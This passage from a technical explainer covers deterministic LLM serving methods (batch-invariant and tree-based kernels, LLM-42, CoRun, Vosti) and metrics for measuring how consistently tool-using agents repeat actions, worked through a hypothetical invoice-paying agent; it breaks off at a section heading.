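The result was batch-invariant in all tests and took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. But the values have to suit the traffic, because processing long documents took up to four times as long with values tuned for short chats as with the best values. Changing the values can also change the output, so a company that wants to repeat a decision later has to record the values it used.

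### Checking tokens and rolling back

A batch-invariant server slows down every customer's requests, including those that don't need deterministic output. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests at once and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, SGLang had to switch the whole batch to the slow kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks them. With most ordinary kernels, the order of addition depends on the size of the batch but not on a request's place in it, so the check gives repeatable results if it always processes the same number of tokens.

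Suppose the check covers four tokens, one already confirmed and the next three proposed by the fast kernels. The model processes all four together and computes which token should follow each. If all three proposals match the computed tokens, the server accepts them, along with a fourth new token from the check. If the first matches but the second doesn't, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the check's token, and discards the third. Every check confirms at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. The server also overwrites the stored keys and values with those from the check, since tiny errors in the stored ones could affect later tokens.

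Customers receive only confirmed tokens, so an agent's harness will never receive an instruction to pay that the server then retracts.

The model can check many tokens at once, which is much more efficient than writing them one at a time. A longer window makes checking more efficient per token but wastes more work when the check fails. The server had to recompute 6.8% of tokens with 32-token windows and 46% with 256-token windows. LLM-42 therefore checks short windows from several requests together. In the test with 11 requests, it produced 911 tokens a second, almost as many as without determinism.

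Later measurements of LLM-42 are less favourable when many requests need the guarantee. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLM-42 threw away 18% of the fast tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. A rounding error may change which sub-networks it selects, and the resulting difference is much larger than the original error. When every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

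LLM-42 also can't yet reuse stored keys and values between the turns of a conversation, so the server would have to reprocess the invoice and the instructions after each of an agent's tool calls. LLM-42 seems best suited to a shared server that runs a few payment decisions alongside a lot of drafting and summarising.

### Padding every batch to the same size

Zhao and colleagues use the same property of ordinary kernels in a different way. Write $F_n$ for a kernel that processes a batch $X$ of *n* requests. In this notation, batch invariance means that, for any sizes *n* and *m*,

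$$x_i = x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$$

Position invariance is weaker. It requires only that if the requests in a batch of fixed size change places, which a permutation *P* represents, the results change places in the same way:

$$F_n(PX) = P\,F_n(X)$$

A position-invariant kernel is therefore enough for repeatability if the batch size never changes. CoRun keeps the batch size constant while the model is generating text by always processing 256 requests at once. If only 100 are active, it fills the other 156 places with dummy requests. Prompts vary too much in length for this, so CoRun processes each new prompt separately.

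For a batch of 32 requests, one round of writing took 19 milliseconds with standard vLLM, 33 with CoRun and 88 with vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Across three large models and several kinds of work, CoRun produced 15–324% more tokens per second than the batch-invariant mode. It does best on big jobs, such as a month's backlog of invoices. When the server has few requests it does worst, and with one active request and more than 64 places it was slower than the batch-invariant mode.

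The evidence that CoRun's outputs are identical is partly a mathematical argument. If two runs are in the same state before a token, fixed batch sizes give them the same logits, and the same random number then gives them the same token, so they are also in the same state before the next one. The accompanying test was small, with 32 prompts per model and outputs of at most eight tokens.

### Different numbers of GPUs

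A large model often needs several GPUs, each of which holds part of every big table of numbers. They each add up part of a sum and then combine their totals. For a sum of eight numbers, one GPU might add them from left to right, while two GPUs would compute

$$(((a+b)+c)+d)+(((e+f)+g)+h)$$

Batch-invariant kernels don't remove this difference. The remedy in Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, is to add in pairs, always in the same pattern:

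$$((a+b)+(c+d))+((e+f)+(g+h))$$

One GPU can do the whole calculation, two can do half each, or four can take a pair each, and the additions are the same in every case. The method is called tree-based invariant kernels (TBIK) because the pattern of additions looks like a family tree.

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B problems from a mathematics competition in 12 set-ups, using three batch sizes with each of four GPU counts. On average, each problem produced 12 different outputs with ordinary software, about 8 with batch-invariant kernels and exactly 1 when TBIK was added to those kernels. Using both took 22–63% longer than ordinary software. A company might accept the slowdown if it wants to use a small test machine to replay decisions made on a larger one. However, all 12 set-ups used the same type of GPU.

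### A formal definition and a proof

Tests of repeatability cover only the conditions that someone thought to try. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead defines deterministic inference precisely and proves, under stated assumptions, that a model server meets the definition.

They start by fixing a configuration: the model's weights, its number formats, and everything else about the hardware and software that can affect a value. Each time the server produces a token for a request, it creates a record of the token and the exact bits of all the logits. The view of a request *r* in an execution *T*, written $\mathrm{view}_r(T)$, is the sequence of its records, leaving out other customers' outputs and any time spent waiting. The server is deterministic if, for any two executions in the same configuration and any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state,

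$$\mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1)$$

The symbol $\preceq$ means "is the beginning of, or equal to". If one execution has produced 40 tokens and the other 60, the first 40 records must match bit for bit. The definition doesn't require the server to finish a request or to compute the model correctly.

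Nor does it mention batches, which makes it broader than batch invariance. Qin and colleagues tested four things that a server may vary:

- **Batching.** They ran 32 prompts alone and in batches of two, four and eight.
- **Prompt chunking.** The server read 18 prompts whole and then in pieces of 64 to 1,024 tokens.
- **Prefill against decode.** The server wrote 128 tokens after each of three prompts (decode). A second copy then read the same text as part of its prompt (prefill), and the researchers compared the logits at each position.
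- **Cache reuse.** The server processed prompts from scratch, and again with keys and values left over from an earlier request.

An agent encounters all four. After each tool call, for example, the server may still have the keys and values it stored for the agent's earlier text, or it may have to process that text again as a prompt.

On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced identical logits in every comparison, and so did SGLang's deterministic mode with one of the two attention programs tested. On Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, neither mode fully passed any of the four tests. The table gives the number of comparisons in which all the logits were identical. FA3 and Triton are the two attention programs.

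| Server on Gemma3-4B | Batching (of 296) | Chunking (of 90) | Prefill against decode (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, standard | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
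| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

A document's logits can vary with the rest of its batch, partly because some of Gemma's layers attend only to a limited span of preceding text. FA3 uses the length of the longest text in the batch to decide whether to enforce that limit, and the decision changes how it divides the sums. A long contract can therefore affect the logits for a short invoice in the same batch. With Triton, SGLang uses different methods to read input and generate output, and the two methods round differently.

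Qin and colleagues say that these mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, since the modes were never guaranteed to have all four properties. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta and lists the models its developers have tested it on, which include a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3. A company should check that its model is on the list and then run its own comparison. The percentages in the table don't show how often ordinary requests would differ, because the prompts were random tokens with lengths chosen to fall near the boundaries where mismatches were likely.

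### How the proof works and what it assumes

Vosti's proof has two layers. The upper layer covers the engine, which schedules requests and manages the stored keys and values. This layer assumes, without examining how each GPU operation works, that the operation returns the result a request would get if it were alone. The central claim is that every stored key and value is identical to what the model would compute from the same text with an empty store. Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, confirms that this is true at the start and that no step of the engine can make it false. The logits therefore depend only on the configuration and the request's own text.

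The lower layer shows that the kernels, which the upper layer treats as sealed boxes, behave as that layer assumes. An analyser compares two uses of each kernel, such as processing a token in a large batch and processing the same token alone. It pairs up the operations that affect the token and uses an automatic logic solver to check that they have the same inputs and occur in the same order. Some attention steps cover only text that is masked from the token, and the analyser must show that these steps do not change the running total at all.

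The engine's design makes the proof feasible. The engine chooses its kernels once, at the start, and never changes them in response to load. It reuses stored keys and values only after comparing the actual tokens, because different tokens can have the same hash. Even so, the proof is about 65,000 lines long, compared with 14,000 for the program. A computer checks the proof in under a minute.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Qin and colleagues trust the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU instructions, the GPU itself, their own analyser and the translation between the two layers. They also assume that certain numbers in the attention step are finite, which Vosti doesn't check while it runs. To test whether the assumptions hold in practice, they made 784 comparisons on each of seven Llama and Gemma models, and all 5,488 matched. Vosti works on only one GPU and doesn't support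 mixture-of-experts models.

Vosti wrote text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but read prompts more slowly. In simulated agent sessions with long outputs, it was 1.1 to 2.2 times as fast as that mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. An agent that reads a 40-page contract and writes one line would mostly be reading its prompt, where Vosti was slower than vLLM's mode.

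### When a difference in logits matters

Vosti's tests count a mismatch if even one bit differs in any logit. Most such differences don't change the output. At a temperature of zero, the model chooses the same token if the top logit leads by more than $2\varepsilon$ and no logit moves by more than $\varepsilon$. With logits of 2 for "pay" and 1 for "hold", at least one logit would have to move by more than 0.5 to reverse the decision. Zhao and colleagues describe MarginGate, a system that uses this margin to save work by checking tokens only when the lead is small.

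Xin and colleagues measured how often the differences change a model's text and its final answers. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems at three levels of server load, with random sampling switched off. With standard SGLang, the text of 790 solutions (60%) changed with the load, but only 33 final answers (2.5%) did. With Llama 3.1 70B, 484 texts and 16 answers changed. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

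The rate could be higher or lower for an agent that handles invoices. Arithmetic problems have one right answer, and different lines of reasoning tend to reach it. The €4,800 invoice has two defensible answers, so a change in the reasoning could more easily change the action.

### Repeating a random choice

A model can repeat a computation exactly even at a temperature above zero. The definition in *Vosti* requires only that two requests start with the same sampler state, meaning the seed and the position reached in the sequence of random numbers. If a company saves this state with the prompt and the settings, a deterministic server will make the same random choices again.

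SGLang's deterministic mode does this by adding a random amount to each logit and taking the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

A hash function computes each $u_i$, a number between 0 and 1, from the seed. This choice of $g_i$ gives every token exactly the probability it would have in an ordinary draw. For example, if "pay" has a logit of 2, "hold" has a logit of 1 and the temperature is 1, "hold" is selected only if its random amount exceeds that of "pay" by more than 1, which happens for 27% of seeds.

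The random numbers have to be tied to the request, not to its position in the batch, or a request that moved to another position would get different numbers. Xin and colleagues found a related fault in SGLang's deterministic mode. Its seeded outputs were stable when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling, but they changed in all 20 tests in which one other request used top-p sampling or no randomness.

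A fixed seed can also hide variation in an agent's decisions. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the mode uses a seed of 42 unless the customer chooses another. An agent with a 27% chance of holding an invoice would then make the same decision in a hundred repeated runs, and the company wouldn't see that the other decision was possible. A company can check whether the decision varies by trying different seeds.

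### What exact repetition leaves open

All these guarantees apply only to a fixed configuration. A new type of GPU, a new version of the kernels or compiler, or a different number format can change the rounding, and new weights change the model. After an upgrade, the server will still be repeatable, but its outputs may differ from those it gave before. Exact repeatability makes such changes easier to trace, because if a seemingly identical request gives a different output on a deterministic server, something in the request or the configuration must have changed.

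An agent's request to the model includes everything its tools have returned, so the request changes even if the database adds the current time to each reply. Guarantees for identical inputs don't cover even harmless changes in wording. Support for agents is also less mature than for single answers, and verl's full determinism doesn't yet work for agents that take several turns.

Repeatability also doesn't make an action right. Qin and colleagues note that a server returning zero for every logit would satisfy their definition. The €4,800 invoice is a less extreme example. If the model is slightly more likely to leave out the delivery charge than to include it, it will pay that invoice on every run when the server is deterministic and the temperature is zero. The company will in effect have a rule on delivery charges that nobody there decided on.

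## How to measure whether an agent repeats its actions

A company that rents access to a model usually can't make its agent exactly repeatable, but it can run the agent several times on the same invoice and count how often the runs agree. The agreement rate depends heavily on which parts of the runs the company compares.

### Five runs on one invoice

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice for €4,510 against the purchase order for €4,500. The amount is under the ceiling of €4,725, so the agent should pay. The company runs the agent five times on a test copy of its accounts, which it resets after each run. The agent has three tools. "Order" looks up the purchase order, "supplier" looks up the supplier's record, and "pay" takes a payee, an amount, a date and a note.

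| Run | Tools in order | Amount paid | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order, supplier, pay | €4,510 | Invoice 881 |
| 2 | order, supplier, pay | €4,510 | Payment for invoice 881 |
| 3 | supplier, order, pay | €4,510 | Invoice 881 |
| 4 | order, supplier, supplier, pay | €4,510 | Invoice 881 |
| 5 | order, supplier, pay | €5,410 | Invoice 881 |

All five payments have the same payee and date, and each lookup has the same arguments wherever it appears. In run 5, the agent swaps two digits in the amount and pays €900 too much.

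Khatchadourian distinguishes five levels at which one could compare such runs: the final decision, the set of tools called, their order, the tools with their arguments, and the tools with their arguments and results. The table below applies these levels to the five runs and adds a comparison of only the payment's payee, amount and date.

| What must be the same | Largest group of matching runs | Share of runs |
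|---|---|---|
| Final decision | all five | 100% |
| Set of tools | all five | 100% |
| Order of tools | 1, 2 and 5 | 60% |
| Order of tools and all arguments | no two match | 20% |
| The same, plus results | no two match | 20% |
| Payee, amount and date paid | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 80% |

The decision is "pay" in every run, so a company that checks only decisions would see perfect repeatability. Comparing the order in which the agent used its tools is misleading here, because it groups the wrong payment with the majority and marks runs 3 and 4 as different, although both paid correctly.

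### Which levels imply others

If two runs make the same sequence of calls with the same arguments, they also use the same tools in the same order, and therefore the same set of tools. Agreement can therefore only fall or stay the same as the comparison becomes more detailed. Runs 1 and 5 show that two runs can match on a less detailed comparison and differ on a more detailed one.

A changed argument can also affect what information the agent retrieves. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes three runs of Claude Sonnet 5 on an invented data error. In each run, the agent called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate. But in one run it searched the history of earlier repairs under a label that matched nothing, while in the other two it used a different label and found an entry covering 50 earlier cases.

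Results add information only if the same request can return different results. In that test the data never changed, so identical arguments always produced identical results. In a working accounts system, somebody might amend the purchase order between two runs, so the same request could return different results.

Where the final decision fits among these levels depends on the agent. For the invoice agent, calling "pay" is the decision, so two runs that use the same set of tools also make the same decision. Many other agents write their decision as text after the last tool call, so two runs can use the same tools and reach different decisions.

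Khatchadourian ran Qwen 2.5 7B, a small public model, eight times per case and found both kinds of mismatch. In one case, all eight runs recorded a decision to repair the data automatically, but one never called the repair tool. In another, all eight called the same five tools, ending with the repair, but seven recorded "quarantine" and one "auto-fix". Some of these labels may again be defaults that the test software filled in. The two cases cancelled out, so average agreement was 99.625% for both decisions and tool order. Someone who looked only at these averages would have concluded that decisions and tool order always varied together.

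### Unanimity

Unanimity is the share of cases on which every run agreed. Write $R_{q1}, \ldots, R_{qk}$ for the records of *k* runs on case *q*, and $\phi$ for the part of the record to compare, such as the order of tools. For a set *Q* of cases,

$$U_\phi = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}\{\phi(R_{q1}) = \cdots = \phi(R_{qk})\}$$

The bold 1 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The invoice above contributes 1 to the unanimity of decisions and of tool sets, and 0 at every other level. A score of 84% means that all the runs agreed on 84% of invoices, not that 84% of runs were alike.

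In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) used the same measure for multiple-choice questions and called it the total agreement rate. They calculated it for both the raw text and the answer a program extracted from it. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" differ as text but match as answers, so a model can score 0% on raw text and 100% on extracted answers.

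A test for unanimity gives the same result whether one run in five differs from the rest or all five differ from each other. The shares in the table above are a less strict measure, modal agreement, which is the size of the largest group of matching runs divided by the number of runs.

A company could also pick one run as a reference and count how many of the others match it, but the result depends on which run it picks. Three of the other four runs start with the same tool as run 1, which gives 75%, but none starts with the same tool as run 3, which gives 0%.

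### Similarity of tool sequences

Other measures give partial credit when two runs are similar but not identical. The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, divides this by the length of the longer sequence, subtracts the result from 1, and averages over all pairs of runs:

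$$\text{TSS} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \frac{d(s_i, s_j)}{\max(|s_i|, |s_j|)}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the sequence of tool names in run *i*, *d* is the edit distance, and $\binom{N}{2}$ is the number of pairs, which is 10 for five runs.

Runs 1, 2 and 5 have identical sequences, so the three pairs among them score 1. Turning any of these sequences into run 3's takes two replacements out of three calls, for a score of 1/3. Run 4 has one extra call in a sequence of four, so it scores 3/4 against each of them. Runs 3 and 4 are two edits apart and score 1/2. The average is

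$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 3 \times \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}}{10} = 0.675$$

Two harmless differences cause the whole loss, and correcting run 5's payment would not change the score. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) use a similar measure, along with others based on which tools the agent calls and how often it calls each one. They note that all these measures ignore the tools' arguments and may penalise valid alternative ways of doing a task.

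### Argument overlap

Yagubyan measures arguments separately. For each pair of runs and each step that both reach, the measure divides the number of arguments they share by the number of distinct arguments in either:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

An argument here is a name with its value, such as "amount: 4,510". Runs 1 and 5 have the same payee, date and note for the payment but different amounts, so they share three of five distinct arguments and score 0.6. Runs 1 and 2 also score 0.6 for the payment, because only their notes differ. The measure therefore gives an overpayment of €900 the same score as a reworded note.

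To get the overall score, consider the ten pairs at each of the first three steps. Run 3 calls a different tool from the others at steps 1 and 2, so four pairs score 0 and six score 1 at each of those steps. At step 3, run 4 is still looking up the supplier, and its four pairs score 0. Among the other six pairs, runs 1 and 3 score 1, four pairs score 0.6, and runs 2 and 5, which differ in both note and amount, score 1/3. The average is

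$$\frac{6 + 6 + (1 + 4 \times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{3})}{30} \approx 0.52$$

Run 4 makes the same payment as run 1, but the payment gets no credit because it comes one step later. Yagubyan acknowledges that lining up runs by step mixes differences in tools with differences in arguments. For the invoice agent, it would be better to compare payments with each other, wherever they occur in each run.

### Repeated success

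A company can use any of these measures without knowing the right action, so they work even for the €4,800 invoice, on which the policy is unclear. When the company does know the right action, it can count successes instead. Here, a run succeeds if it pays €4,510 to the right supplier on the right date.

Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency from the share of runs that succeed, *p*. The variance of a yes-or-no result is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half. They divide the variance by this maximum and subtract it from 1:

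$$1 - \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = 1 - 4p + 4p^2 = (2p-1)^2$$

Four of the five runs succeed, so the invoice scores $(1.6 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. An agent would score 1 whether it got all five runs right or all five wrong, so readers also need the success rate. The score also counts any two failed runs as agreeing, even if one overpaid the invoice and the other held it.

A company may care more about how often the agent succeeds every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this called pass^k ("pass hat k") with their set of simulated customer-service tasks. Researchers who study code generation already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That suits code, because tests can pick out the attempt that works. Customers, however, need the agent to get their request right each time, so pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If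 *c* of *n* runs on a task succeeded, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The formulas count groups of *k* different runs. Five runs form ten pairs. Six of those pairs leave out run 5, the only failed run, so pass^2 is 0.6. Every pair contains at least one correct payment, so pass@2 is 1. For groups of three, pass^3 is 0.4 and pass@3 is still 1. With *k* = 1, both measures equal the success rate of 0.8.

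*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, as an optimistic bound on an agent's performance, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, as a pessimistic one. For an agent that pays invoices, pass@k is mostly irrelevant, because a correct second attempt doesn't reverse a wrong payment made on the first.

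Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^k on average, because it in effect allows the same run to count more than once. Here, it gives $0.8^3 = 0.51$ instead of 0.4. A company should also calculate pass^k for each invoice before averaging. If an agent always succeeds on one invoice and always fails on another, the average pass^3 is 0.5, but cubing the overall success rate of 0.5 gives 0.125.

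### How the number of runs changes the score

Suppose an agent gives its usual answer in 90% of runs and one other answer in the rest. The chance that *k* independent runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k$$

The chance that all runs agree is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Khatchadourian uses this example to show that unanimity can fall without any change in the agent, because more runs give it more chances to differ. The next table shows the same agent's average score on several measures, assuming its usual answer is the right one.

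| Runs per invoice | Unanimity | Modal agreement | Agreement between pairs of runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 91% | 82% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 82% | 0.71 |
| 8 | 43% | 90% | 82% | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 90% | 82% | 0.64 |

Agreement between pairs is the only one of these measures whose average doesn't depend on the number of runs. Outcome consistency is too high on average when there are few runs, because small samples tend to look more one-sided than the agent is. Modal agreement is too high for the same reason, and the error is more noticeable for less repeatable agents. For example, an agent that decided by tossing a coin would average 75% modal agreement with three runs, but close to 50% with many. A comparison of two agents should therefore use the same number of runs for each.

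Perfect agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the company writes down the expected payment in advance, and *n* independent runs all match it. If the agent deviates at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing no deviation is $(1-r)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the solution to

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

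because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, for samples of more than 30. With 300 matching runs, the agent may still deviate up to 1% of the time. With only five, the approximation is poor, and the exact bound is 45%. To show that an agent deviates on a particular invoice less than once in a thousand runs, a company would need about 3,000 runs without a deviation.

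The runs also have to be independent. On a deterministic server with a fixed seed, 300 runs count as only one.

Repeating the same invoices can't show how the agent handles others, either. If a company tests *M* invoices *N* times each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate, as an estimate for all invoices of that kind, as

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{NM}$$

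Here $\rho$ is the agent's true success rate on an invoice, $\tau^2$ is how much that rate varies between invoices, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over invoices. More repeats shrink only the second term. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

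That simulation assumed success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the same assumption, the formula gives a standard error of 0.068 for 20 invoices with 20 runs each, and 0.029 for 200 invoices with two runs each. A company with a fixed budget should usually test many invoices a few times each, and run many repeats only on the few where a mistake would be most expensive.

### Which differences matter on an invoice

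Yagubyan concludes that variation in tool arguments is "benign", because argument overlap didn't predict success in 1,140 runs of 19 office tasks. This is plausible for search terms and the wording of emails, which varied a lot. But none of the ten tools tested made payments, and an average over all arguments doesn't distinguish a reworded note from a wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in their customer-service tests.

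For payments, the payee, amount and date should match exactly. The payee should be identified by bank account, not just by name, since "Halden Ltd" and "Halden Limited" may be the same company, while the same name with a new account number may be a fraud. The wording of the note can vary, but the invoice number should be a separate field that must also match, because the supplier needs it to find the payment in its records.

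*τ-bench* similarly compares the database at the end of each run with the correct final state, and checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. The agent can look things up in any order and word its replies as it likes. In the invoice example, runs 1 to 4 would pass and run 5 would fail, provided the comparison skips the note.

Yao and colleagues point out that a run can reach the correct final state and still break the rules, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it. An invoice agent might pay the right amount without ever looking at the purchase order. The company can test for this by requiring the agent to look up the purchase order before every payment, which is much less restrictive than requiring an identical sequence of tool calls.

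Bouchard and Chauhan suggest using another language model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. This could help with notes and emails, where many wordings are acceptable. For amounts and account numbers, an ordinary program that compares the values is cheaper to run and always gives the same result for the same pair of runs.

### How a score can be too high

Comparing actions usually requires normalisation, which converts different ways of writing the same thing to a single form. Software often sends a tool's arguments as a list of named fields whose order has no effect, so sorting the fields first makes sense. But normalisation can remove real differences. A program that strips punctuation from amounts will correctly match "4,510" with "4510", but it will also match both with "45.10".

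Missing data can have the same effect. Suppose run 5 had timed out just after the agent paid, and the company had left it out because its record was incomplete. The agent paid correctly in the other four runs, so outcome consistency would rise from 0.36 to 1. Filling the gap with a default decision is no better, because every failed run then appears to agree with the others.

If the recorder loses every lookup, all five runs appear to consist of a single call to "pay", so they appear to agree perfectly on the order of tools. Khatchadourian tested this kind of loss on 48 runs of two small models, in 16 groups of three that agreed perfectly. Deleting the first call, or all calls, from every record left the agreement perfect. Checking that the required tools appeared in the records caught only half of the deletions, because the tools were optional in the other half of the runs. Comparing each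 record with a separate log of completed calls caught all of them.

A record can also be empty because the agent took no actions. One model in Khatchadourian's earlier tests scored 100% for repeating its tool sequence because it never used a tool.

A company should therefore report how many runs it planned, how many it could compare, and how much the missing runs could change the result. In a later test, Khatchadourian excluded 10 of 200 three-run groups because one run in each of the ten lacked a valid record. If the runs within each of those ten groups had disagreed, the share of unanimous groups would have been up to five percentage points lower across all 200 than across the remaining 190.

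## What agents do when the same task is run again

An agent given the same task several times usually takes more than one sequence of steps, and on many tasks it also reaches different results. The tools it calls, the arguments it gives them and its final decisions vary by different amounts. Most of the evidence comes from models that their developers have since replaced.

### How an early difference grows

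Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next step. Suppose the agent can search the company's email before deciding whether to pay the €4,800 invoice. In one run, it searches for the order number, finds only the original order, and holds the invoice. In another, it searches for the supplier's name, finds a message in which the buyer agreed to pay for delivery, and pays the invoice. Both searches were sensible and may have been almost equally likely, but they left the model with different facts for its decision.

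Longer tasks give runs more chances to diverge, just as longer texts do. But runs can also converge again. In the first run, for example, the agent might later search for the supplier's name and find the same message.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of office tasks in business software, includes an expense reimbursement task similar to the invoice example. A Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 0.10 all three times, which looks more like a consistent mistake than bad luck. Scores varied most on tasks that involved several applications and least on simple tasks in a single application, which fits the idea that early differences compound.

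Bjarnason and colleagues ran six coding-agent set-ups ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which builds on that work, reports that the runs also diverged early, within the first few percent of their tokens.

### Where runs separate

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) looked at which step causes repeated runs to split. The agent answered 200 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs, mixed in with eight irrelevant ones. It could search for titles, read a text or give its answer. Mehta ran each question ten times on each of four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B) at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. All four now have successors.

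On average, ten runs of the same question produced 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude, 2.4 with GPT-5, 3.2 with Gemini and 4.2 with Llama. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was also less accurate on the questions where its runs diverged early (72%, against 86% on the others). Mehta's explanation is that the first search largely determines what follows. But a hard question could also cause both the early divergence and the wrong answer.

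Yagubyan found that when runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time, and recommends a monitor that compares only those steps with a reference run. The figure is less striking given that even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, which left few later steps where runs could first differ. The monitor would also work poorly for the invoice agent, which makes its payment in the last step. In the earlier example of five runs, the run that overpaid by €900 began with the same two lookups as a correct run.

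Mehta also tested the effect of temperature, with 20 questions and five runs each. The table shows the average number of different sequences.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

On these questions, the lower temperature made the agents more repeatable and changed accuracy by at most two percentage points for any model. GPT-5's results changed so little with temperature that the service may have been ignoring the setting, which OpenAI has restricted on its reasoning models. Mehta found something similar with Gemini. It at first appeared almost perfectly repeatable, with more than 99% of runs identical even at a temperature of 0.7, and its runs began to vary only when Mehta also set top-p to 0.95.

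### The same tools with different arguments

Yagubyan ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or adding up the value of some stock, for a total of 1,140 runs. The temperature was set to 1, and the simulated tools always returned the same result for the same request. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all now several generations old.

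The agents were more consistent in which tools they called than in the arguments they passed. The average similarity of tool sequences was 0.87, while the average overlap of arguments was 0.69. The final messages to the user were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons, even where the tool calls matched.

Both measures were lower for vague requests. On four deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", argument overlap was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the rest, and the similarity of tool sequences was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Differences between models in argument overlap were too small to distinguish from chance. Yagubyan concludes that a company gains more by clarifying its tasks than by switching models. That may well be right, but the vague and clear tasks were different tasks. A stronger test would compare vague and clarified versions of the same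 task.

Yagubyan also found that runs succeeded 90% of the time where tool sequences were very similar and 61% where they weren't.

This result, like the finding that differences in arguments were benign, depends on what counted as success. A run had to call the required tools, its main arguments had to match a pattern, and its reply had to contain the expected kind of content. For the task of valuing the electronics in stock, the published criteria require a search in the right category and a reply that contains a number, but not necessarily the right number. A similar rule would accept a payment of €5,410 for the €4,510 invoice. If the scoring doesn't check an argument, variation in it can't affect the score. The rule about required tools, however, links unusual sequences to failure, because a run that skips a required tool has an unusual sequence and fails automatically.

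### The same decision by different routes

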